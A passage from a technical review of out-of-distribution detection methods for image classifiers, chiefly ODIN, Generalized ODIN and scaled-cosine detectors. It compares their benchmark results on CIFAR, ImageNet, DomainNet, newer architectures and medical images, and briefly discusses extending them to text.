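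LeVine and colleagues explain this by saying that training raises g on images the network misclassifies, and that outliers have features similar to those images. They matched each outlier to the CIFAR-10 test image with the most similar network features. The network classified 76.4% of these matched images correctly, compared with 91.9% of all the test images.

AbeT should then fail when the network makes too few mistakes to learn from. On handwritten digits, with textures as outliers, its AUROC fell from 95.5% when training accuracy was 88.3% to 7.9% when training accuracy reached 98.2%.

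This may explain why g is lower for outliers than for familiar images in some experiments and higher in others. When a network makes almost no mistakes in training, nearly all the pressure is to lower g, most strongly on images the network finds difficult. Outliers may then have a low g, as they did on CIFAR-10 in Hsu and colleagues' tests. When the network makes more mistakes, the pressure to raise g can be stronger. But this explanation fits the dropout experiment poorly, because dropout should cause more mistakes during training, yet it made g lower for outliers than for familiar images.

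### The cost of retraining

Unlike ODIN, which works with any trained classifier, Generalized ODIN requires training the network with the new output layer, so someone who has a trained model but no training data cannot use it.

It also makes the classifier somewhat less accurate when there are many classes:

| Training data and network | Ordinary | DeConf-I | DeConf-E | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
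| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 78.5% | 76.0% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 with dropout | 78.2% | 77.4% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 77.0% | 75.8% | 76.4% | 75.9% |

DeConf-C's accuracy on CIFAR-100 drops by 2.7 points, which means 270 more wrong labels on the 10,000 test images. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the network can reduce its training loss by adjusting g instead of raising h for the correct class. Dropout recovers about half of the lost accuracy but makes DeConf-C worse at detecting outliers.

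### A similar method with no settings to tune

Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, arrived at nearly the same design as DeConf-C without the probabilistic argument. They borrowed cosine scores from face recognition, where networks have to compare people who were not in the training data. Their logits are cosines multiplied by a scale s, which the network predicts from the features:

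$$s(x) = \exp(\mathrm{BN}(w_s^\top z + b_s))$$

The scale corresponds to 1/g, but it can be any positive number, whereas 1/g is always above 1. The detection score is the largest cosine, without the scale. The method uses no input perturbation, so there is no ε to choose and the operator sets only the threshold.

Techapanurak and colleagues compared it with ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, both tuned on outliers from each test dataset. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROCs included:

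| Outliers | Baseline | ODIN, tuned | Mahalanobis, tuned | Scaled cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped, no frame | 79.3% | 88.5% | 93.2% | 97.3% |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 77.1% | 88.1% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| LSUN, cropped, no frame | 78.5% | 87.9% | 85.4% | 95.5% |
| House numbers | 77.4% | 91.6% | 96.5% | 96.9% |
| Photographs of food | 84.4% | 90.8% | 67.1% | 90.8% |

The scaled cosine method matched or beat the tuned detectors on all five sets. With a Wide ResNet, the Mahalanobis detector still did slightly better on the shrunk images.

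"No frame" refers to a flaw the team discovered in the cropped images that Liang and colleagues published. Each image has a black border two pixels wide, which no CIFAR image has. ODIN's AUROC on the cropped TinyImageNet images was 94.5% with the border, six points higher than without it, while the border raised the scaled cosine method's AUROC by only 0.6 points. The 2017 results on cropped patches, including ODIN's headline figure, may therefore also be too favorable.

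The method was faster than ODIN because it needs only one forward pass. For a batch of 128 images on the DenseNet, it took 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.19 for ODIN. It lowered classification accuracy about as much as Generalized ODIN did, by 1.3 points for the DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and 2.5 for the Wide ResNet. An operator can avoid this loss by using a standard network for classification and the cosine network only for detection, but then has to train and run both.

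A further experiment varied the design one part at a time, using a Wide ResNet and shrunk TinyImageNet images:

| Design | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 89.2% | 76.6% |
| Ordinary logits, predicted scale | 95.7% | 88.7% |
| Cosine, scale fixed at 32 | 96.5% | 89.0% |
| Cosine, scale fixed at 64 | 87.1% | 95.7% |
| Cosine, scale fixed at 128 | 62.0% | 94.8% |
| Cosine, predicted scale | 95.2% | 91.3% |
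| Cosine, predicted scale, no weight decay on last layer | 97.7% | 95.8% |

A fixed scale can work about as well as a predicted one, but the best value depends on the training data. Predicting the scale removes the need to search for that value. Weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training, also changed results by several points when applied to the last layer. Hsu and colleagues likewise did not apply it to the weights in h.

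Predicting a scale raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 by 12.1 points even without cosines. The comparable change in Hsu and colleagues' experiments, from the baseline to DeConf-I without perturbation, raised it by only 1.5 points. The two teams used different networks and scale formulas, so the benefit for ordinary logits seems to depend on these choices.

### Why cosine scores help

Techapanurak and colleagues left open why their method works so well. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) offers a partial explanation. It treats an input's logits as a vector with a length and a direction. Once the network classifies a training image correctly, it can reduce the loss further by lengthening the vector without changing its direction. Training therefore keeps making the logits larger, which raises the network's confidence even when its predictions no longer change.

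In a cosine network, the class scores cannot grow in this way. The network can still enlarge its logits by lowering g or raising s, but the detector uses neither. The largest cosine measures only how well the features match the direction of a known class. This would explain why h remains useful on CIFAR-100 when g does not.

A network trained without cosines can still benefit from them without retraining. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) removed the lengths of the features and weights in already trained classifiers. This preserved most of the detection performance, with little loss in classification accuracy. Comparing the features with each class's average features, instead of its weights, then improved detection by a large margin.

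Logit normalization (LogitNorm) divides the logits by their length during training. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) found that this can make the network's features, which a detector relies on, collapse, and proposed a correction based on an input's distance from the boundaries between classes.

LeVine and colleagues compared cosines with inner products in AbeT on CIFAR-10. The average FPR95 was 12.5% with cosines and 30.4% with inner products, which agrees with Hsu and colleagues' preference for cosines. Adding ODIN's perturbation worsened AbeT's FPR95 on ImageNet from 40.0% to 41.8%.

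### Later tests of Generalized ODIN

LeVine and colleagues also ran Generalized ODIN on new networks and compared it with published results for the baseline and ODIN. The table gives the average FPR95 over four outlier sets:

| Training data | Baseline | ODIN | Generalized ODIN | AbeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.5% | 39.1% | 26.9% | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.7% | 73.4% | 47.1% | 31.2% |
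| ImageNet | 77.0% | 73.0% | 52.8% | 40.0% |

Generalized ODIN substantially outperformed ODIN on average, but ODIN did much better on patches cropped from LSUN. For CIFAR-10, ODIN's FPR95 on those patches was 2.3%, compared with 38.4% for Generalized ODIN.

The OpenOOD benchmark of Zhang and colleagues gives a less favorable picture. It leaves out the shrunk TinyImageNet and LSUN images because of their artifacts, and separates outliers that resemble the training data ("near") from those that do not ("far"). The AUROCs, first for the baseline and then for Generalized ODIN, were:

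| Training data | Near outliers | Far outliers | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% → 89.1% | 90.7% → 95.5% | 95.1% → 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% → 77.2% | 77.8% → 85.7% | 77.3% → 74.5% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 83.3% → 77.3% | 90.1% → 92.3% | 86.4% → 84.6% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.0% → 70.8% | 85.2% → 85.5% | 76.2% → 74.9% |

Generalized ODIN clearly improved on the baseline for far outliers in the two CIFAR tests. For near outliers, it did worse than the baseline in every test except CIFAR-10. Hsu and colleagues had also found, in their own experiments on larger photographs, that new classes in the same style as the training images were the hardest outliers to detect.

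The gain on the full ImageNet nearly disappeared, although LeVine and colleagues had found a large one there. Their outliers were plants, scenes and textures, which are closer to the benchmark's far group than to its near group. They also trained their networks from scratch, whereas Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an existing network for 30 epochs (passes through the training data) when a method had no official ImageNet weights. A network that has already learned its features with an ordinary output layer may benefit less from a new one.

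*RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) still includes Generalized ODIN in a comparison of 34 detectors. Its CIFAR-100 figures for Generalized ODIN match the benchmark's, so they do not count as a second measurement.

Cosine scores did better on near outliers in a test with larger photographs. Techapanurak and Okatani (2021), in *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, trained ResNet-50 networks on 20 dog breeds and used five other breeds as outliers. With networks trained from scratch, the AUROC was 61.1% for the baseline and 68.8% for the scaled cosine method. With networks pretrained on ImageNet, the figures were 88.7% and 94.1%. ImageNet contains some of the outlier breeds, but Techapanurak and Okatani kept this overlap on purpose because it could also occur in practice. On 46 classes of food, with 47 other dishes as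 outliers, the cosine method's advantage was only about one point.

In separate tests on five classification tasks, the cosine layer raised accuracy on all five when the networks were trained from scratch, for example from 18.2% to 36.0% for classifying car models. When the networks started from ImageNet weights, it lowered accuracy on all five, by 0.9 to 3.9 points.

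## How ODIN performs on larger images, newer networks and other data

An image can be unfamiliar because it shows a new kind of object or a known object in a new style. Hsu and colleagues tested these cases separately with DomainNet, a collection of images in 345 classes that includes photographs, sketches, infographics and quick doodles. They trained a ResNet-34 on photographs from 173 of the classes. Each photograph was 224 × 224 pixels, 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR image.

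Photographs of the other 172 classes differ from the training data only in what they show, which Hsu and colleagues call semantic shift. Drawings of the 173 known classes differ only in style, which they call non-semantic shift. Drawings of the other classes differ in both ways. The table compares the baseline with ODIN\*, which uses T = 1000 and an ε chosen from familiar images:

| Outliers | Shift | AUROC, baseline → ODIN\* | TNR95, baseline → ODIN\* |
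|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, new classes | Semantic | 75.1% → 69.9% | 15.3% → 15.4% |
| Sketches, known classes | Non-semantic | 75.5% → 80.7% | 20.1% → 31.2% |
| Infographics, known classes | Non-semantic | 79.6% → 82.7% | 23.5% → 27.8% |
| Doodles, known classes | Non-semantic | 78.8% → 96.4% | 21.1% → 79.9% |
| Sketches, new classes | Both | 81.8% → 85.7% | 25.2% → 36.8% |
| Infographics, new classes | Both | 82.1% → 85.3% | 24.8% → 31.7% |
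| Doodles, new classes | Both | 80.5% → 96.9% | 22.1% → 83.6% |

The baseline detected new classes about as well as new styles. ODIN\* was worse than the baseline on new classes but better on every new style. When the style was already new, making the class new as well did little to improve detection, raising ODIN\*'s AUROC by only 0.5 points for doodles.

ODIN's score therefore seems to respond more to how an image looks than to whether its class is known. The reason may be U₁, the mean gap between the top logit and the others. A photograph of an unknown animal has fur, eyes and a natural background, which can raise the logits of a few known animals far above the rest. A doodle has only a few lines on a blank background, so the network may have little evidence for any class and produce logits that are close together. This explanation is untested because Hsu and colleagues did not publish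 the logits, but it fits ODIN's weak results when CIFAR-20 images served as outliers for a CIFAR-80 network.

DeConf-C\*, which learns a replacement for the temperature, had the same weakness. Its AUROC was 96.9% for doodles of known classes but 69.8% for photographs of new classes.

### Whether a detector should reject a familiar object in a new style

At the threshold that accepts 95% of photographs of known objects, ODIN\* would reject about 80% of doodles of known objects but only 15% of photographs of unknown objects. This suits a system that should answer only for ordinary photographs, but it is a serious fault in one meant to recognize known objects in any style.

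Zhang and colleagues argue for the second aim, because a person would not call a blurred dog an unknown object. Their OpenOOD benchmark includes a "full-spectrum" test that also counts blurred or otherwise corrupted images, artistic renderings and newly collected photographs of known classes as familiar. On ImageNet, this lowered the baseline's AUROC from 76.0% to 60.8% for hard-to-detect outliers and from 85.2% to 72.3% for easier ones. Most detectors lost more than 10 points on the harder outliers.

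Rejecting the altered images would still often prevent a wrong label. The classifier labeled 76.2% of the ordinary ImageNet images correctly, but only 54.4% of the mixture of ordinary and altered images, so its accuracy on the altered images alone must be below 54.4%.

### Results on the OpenOOD benchmark

The benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined "near" outliers as images that differ from the training data only in their classes, and "far" outliers as images that also differ clearly in style or source. Zhang and colleagues kept a similar division for CIFAR but grouped the ImageNet outliers by how hard detectors found them. The table gives AUROCs for the baseline, ODIN and the best detector that works with an already trained network:

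| Training data and network | Near: baseline | Near: ODIN | Near: best | Far: baseline | Far: ODIN | Far: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 88.0% | 82.9% | 90.6% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.3% | 79.9% | 81.1% | 77.8% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 80.3% | 83.7% | 90.1% | 91.7% | 93.9% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 74.8% | 78.2% | 85.2% | 89.5% | 95.7% |

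ODIN was worse than the baseline on near outliers in all four settings and better on far outliers in three of them. The pattern matches the DomainNet results. Chen and colleagues' figures for ODIN on CIFAR-10 average to the same values as the first row, so they are probably the same measurements.

On the full ImageNet, ODIN and the energy score both had an AUROC of 89.5% for far outliers, and the maximum logit score had 89.6%. The other two scores need only one forward pass, so ODIN's additional gradient step brought no visible benefit there. On near outliers, the softmax score with ordinary calibration, which uses a milder temperature, had a higher AUROC than ODIN in every setting, for example 77.1% against 74.8% on the full ImageNet.

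The best detector on the full ImageNet was ASH, which removes small activations. It led ODIN by 6.3 points on far outliers but only 3.4 on near ones. Progress since ODIN has thus been slower on near outliers, which ODIN handles worst. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers have mostly designed and tested their methods on far outliers.

For the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues searched for the settings that gave each detector the highest AUROC on validation outliers. For CIFAR, these outliers are 1,000 images from 20 TinyImageNet classes that are left out of the test. For ImageNet, they are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the far test sets. Zhang and colleagues do not list the T and ε used for ODIN.

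The CIFAR-10 result suggests that the search did not include the baseline's settings, T = 1 and ε = 0. The validation outliers and one of the two near test sets both come from TinyImageNet. With images this similar, a search that included those settings would probably have avoided the five-point loss.

### Convolutional networks in 2026

Researchers still include ODIN in new comparisons, mostly as an older method to beat. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, tested it on four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The outliers were plants and animals from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and textures. The table gives the average FPR95:

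| Network | Baseline | ODIN | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 68.8% | 55.9% | 19.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 64.8% | 56.5% | 17.0% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 70.5% | 54.2% | 29.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 63.5% | 49.5% | 24.3% |

ODIN improved on the baseline for every network but still accepted about half of the outliers. The best detector was always Catalyst combined with ReAct, which caps unusually large activations.

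Catalyst uses information that ODIN does not see directly. The last convolutional layer of these networks produces many small maps, called channels, each showing where in the image a certain feature appears. The network averages each map into one number before computing the logits. The average does not distinguish a feature that is strong in one place from one that is weak everywhere. Catalyst instead calculates a statistic $f_i(x)$ for each channel, such as its mean, standard deviation or maximum, limits it to a value c, and adds the results:

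$$\gamma(x) = \sum_i \min(f_i(x), c)$$

It then multiplies another detector's score by γ(x). Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar image both score 10, but their γ values are 6 and 4. Their new scores are 60 and 40, which a threshold can separate. The extra calculation adds less than 0.01% to the computation in a forward pass.

Hassan and colleagues did not use the OpenOOD protocol, partly because it relies on validation outliers. They followed the published selection procedures for the older detectors, but they do not give ODIN's T or ε in the main text.

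*DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, tests ResNet-50 on the same four outlier sets and one more. Averaged over the four shared sets, the baseline's FPR95 is 65.1% in *DAVIS* and 64.8% in *Catalyst*, while ODIN's is 52.7% in *DAVIS* and 56.5% in *Catalyst*. The baseline has no settings to choose, so the larger difference for ODIN probably comes from its settings or code.

The two benchmarks also give opposite results for ODIN on CIFAR-10. Hassan and colleagues found that ODIN raised the average AUROC of a ResNet-18 from 91.2% to 95.2%, whereas it lowered the AUROC in OpenOOD. Three of the six outlier sets that Hassan and colleagues used consist of LSUN or iSUN images, and Zhang and colleagues exclude the shrunk LSUN images because they contain artifacts.

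ODIN's improvements were not limited to those sets. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN also reduced FPR95 from 64.8% to 33.1% on house numbers, from 60.2% to 36.7% on scenes from Places and from 56.6% to 38.5% on textures. If a results table says only "ODIN", a reader cannot tell whether a poor figure is due to the method, the network or the chosen settings.

### Newer networks and a vision transformer

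The DAVIS experiments also include networks with newer designs. Swin-B is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how to combine information from them. ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers. The table gives FPR95 and then AUROC, averaged over the four outlier sets from the Catalyst tests and OpenImage-O:

| Network | Baseline | ODIN | Best detector |
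|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.5%, 83.0% | 54.0%, 87.7% | 22.8%, 95.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 64.6%, 82.7% | 51.2%, 87.4% | 29.7%, 93.2% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.3%, 80.7% | 58.7%, 86.7% | 33.5%, 92.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 67.1%, 82.5% | 68.2%, 78.4% | 47.0%, 88.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.1%, 74.3% | 77.6%, 59.0% | 39.4%, 90.2% |
| Swin-B | 61.3%, 81.8% | 85.6%, 46.4% | 37.2%, 91.6% |

ODIN helped on the three older designs and lowered the AUROC on the three newer ones. On Swin-B, its AUROC fell below 50%, so outliers usually scored higher than familiar images, even though the outliers included plants, scenes and textures, the kinds of images ODIN detected well with a ResNet-50.

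The best detector in each row uses DAVIS, which either adds a multiple of each channel's standard deviation to its average or replaces the average with the maximum. On the two newest designs, DAVIS worked best with a detector that measures the distance to nearby training images instead of using the logits. Hassan and colleagues chose the multiple by adding noise to familiar images and treating the results as outliers. As in *Catalyst*, the main text gives no T or ε for ODIN.

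Like ODIN, other detectors failed on newer networks. ASH had an AUROC of 94.3% on ResNet-50 but only 16.5% on Swin-B. Zhang and colleagues had already found that ASH and ReAct, the two strongest detectors on ResNet-50, did much worse on transformers. They suspect that researchers have adapted most detectors to convolutional networks.

Hassan and colleagues blame differences in network design. The newer networks use smoother activation functions (GELU or SiLU) instead of ReLU, and Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B also rescale their activations differently. The team measured more overlap between the average activations of familiar and unfamiliar images in such networks.

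Their own experiment makes the activation function an unlikely cause of ODIN's failure. They trained ResNet-18 networks with different activation functions. On CIFAR-10, ODIN's FPR95 was 29.0% with ReLU, 19.3% with SiLU and 18.2% with GELU. On CIFAR-100, it stayed between 65% and 68%. The cause is more likely to be the rescaling, another part of the design or how the networks were trained.

A high temperature could cause the reversal on Swin-B if the network's top logit usually exceeds the mean logit by more for outliers than for in-distribution images.

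On ConvNeXt-B, the energy score had an AUROC of 87.3%, so the network's logits contain useful information about how familiar an input is. ODIN's AUROC was 59.0%, so comparing the top logit with the mean logit, or perturbing the image, lost much of this information. Running ODIN with ε = 0 and several temperatures would show which step is responsible.

### How ε changes the scores at a fixed temperature

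*Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, a September 2026 study, examines how much a detector's decision depends on which familiar images its operator happened to collect. It runs ODIN with fixed values of T = 1000 and ε = 0.0014.

The detector in question measures the distance from an input's features to the average of the nearest class, with an added penalty for some inputs. The class averages come from a limited set of reference images, and a different sample would move them slightly. To measure the effect, the researchers did the following:

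1. They drew a new reference set at random from the original one, allowing repeats and keeping the number of images in each class.
2. They recalculated the class averages and the score of each test input.
3. They repeated this 200 times and took the standard deviation of each input's scores, which they call its verdict instability.

For most inputs, the instability is approximately

$$I(x) \approx \frac{\sigma(x)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

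where n is the number of reference images in the nearest class and σ(x) is the spread of that class in the direction of the input. If the spread is 2, the instability is 0.1 with 400 reference images and 0.2 with 100. With a threshold of 5, an input that scores 5.1 could easily change sides, but one that scores 7 is safe.

The researchers then calculated rank correlations between this instability and 11 common detection scores, including ODIN's. They set every score so that higher values mean more unfamiliar inputs. A negative correlation for ODIN therefore means that inputs with higher ODIN scores tend to get more stable decisions from the distance detector. The researchers compared inputs within the same group to keep the difference between familiar images and outliers from dominating the result.

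They used a vision transformer that had learned its features without labels, and trained a simple classifier on those features to supply the logits. Keeping T at 1000, they varied ε:

| ε | Correlation, CIFAR-100 | Correlation, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.273 | −0.221 |
| 0.0005 | −0.227 | −0.159 |
| 0.001 | −0.194 | −0.115 |
| 0.0014 | −0.179 | −0.087 |
| 0.002 | −0.165 | −0.055 |
| 0.004 | −0.142 | +0.002 |

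At ε = 0, ODIN's correlations are close to those of the maximum logit score (−0.263 and −0.220), as expected at such a high temperature. As ε increases, the ranking changes, and on ImageNet it is no longer related to the instability.

The correlation concerns the stability of the distance detector's decisions, not ODIN's. It does not measure how well ODIN detects outliers, so a value near zero is compatible with good or bad detection. The study does not report ODIN's AUROC.

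ODIN also takes more computation than the study's other ten scores, which can use features that the network has computed once and stored. ODIN has to start again from the pixels and compute a gradient for every image, which took about 20 minutes per network on a single graphics card.

### Medical images

The same study includes DermaMNIST, a collection of small pictures of skin lesions. It covers seven types of lesion, with 80 reference images for the rarest and 4,693 for the most common. When the researchers repeated their tests with three other networks, ODIN's correlation with instability was positive in all nine runs on these pictures, ranging from 0.07 to 0.37. The researchers attribute this reversal to the logits' dependence on how common each class is. Rare lesions tend to get lower logits, and their class averages are less certain because they are calculated from fewer images.

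This dependence could be a problem for detection. The two rarest types of lesion make up 179 of the 7,007 reference images, or 2.6%. If the test images had the same proportions, a detector could reject every image of both types and still accept 95% of familiar images, so FPR95 would not reveal the error. A hospital would need to check the acceptance rate for each known disease separately, especially because a rare disease may be the one a doctor most needs to see. The study does not report how many images of each type ODIN rejects.

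New diseases and new cameras also correspond to the two kinds of shift in DomainNet. A new camera changes the whole image, while a new disease may differ from a known one only in small details of the lesion. This fits Kim and colleagues' dermatology results, in which input perturbation helped with new cameras but not with new diseases. Good results on images from a new camera are therefore poor evidence that a detector will flag an unknown disease.

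### Text and other kinds of output

The OpenOOD, Catalyst and DAVIS comparisons test ODIN only on images. Zhang and colleagues planned to add language tasks in a later version of their benchmark and left open whether detectors designed for image classifiers would work on those tasks.

Temperature scaling needs no change for text, because a sentence classifier also produces logits. As with images, it cannot help a classifier with only two classes, such as one that labels reviews positive or negative. It could help a classifier that sorts customers' messages into 100 topics.

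The perturbation is harder to apply. Raising a pixel's value slightly gives a slightly brighter pixel, but there is no word slightly above "bank". Language models first convert each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. ODIN's step can act on the embedding e instead:

$$\tilde{e} = e + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_e \log S_{\hat{y}}(e;T)\right)$$

The perturbed embedding usually does not match any real word, but ODIN can still use it because it needs the changed input only to compute a score. Replacing each changed embedding with that of the nearest real word would often restore the original sentence, undoing the perturbation. The published values of ε do not carry over to embeddings, whose scale differs from that of pixels and varies between models.

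ODIN is also harder to apply to large language models, which produce a separate set of probabilities for each word or part of a word, so a detector has to combine many scores into one. A low score may mean only that several continuations are equally good. After "My favorite color is", a model may divide its probability among many colors even though the sentence is familiar. ODIN also needs the model's logits and gradients, which people who can only send messages to the model do not have.

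Even within image analysis, detectors designed for classification may not suit other tasks. Zhang and colleagues applied three simple scores to a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph of the face. The network gives a probability to every age from 0 to 100 and averages the ages with these weights, so it has a softmax score like a classifier's. The outliers were textures and scenes, which look nothing like faces:

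| Score | AUROC, textures | AUROC, scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 58.4% | 39.7% |
| Maximum logit | 59.6% | 41.5% |
| Energy | 45.3% | 63.7% |

Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that such detectors apply to new tasks, but each score did worse than chance on one of the two sets. They left out more complex detectors, which would have needed tuning. A softmax score is also a doubtful sign that an input is familiar when the task is estimating age, because a network that splits its probability between 34 and 35 gets a low score even though its estimate is precise.
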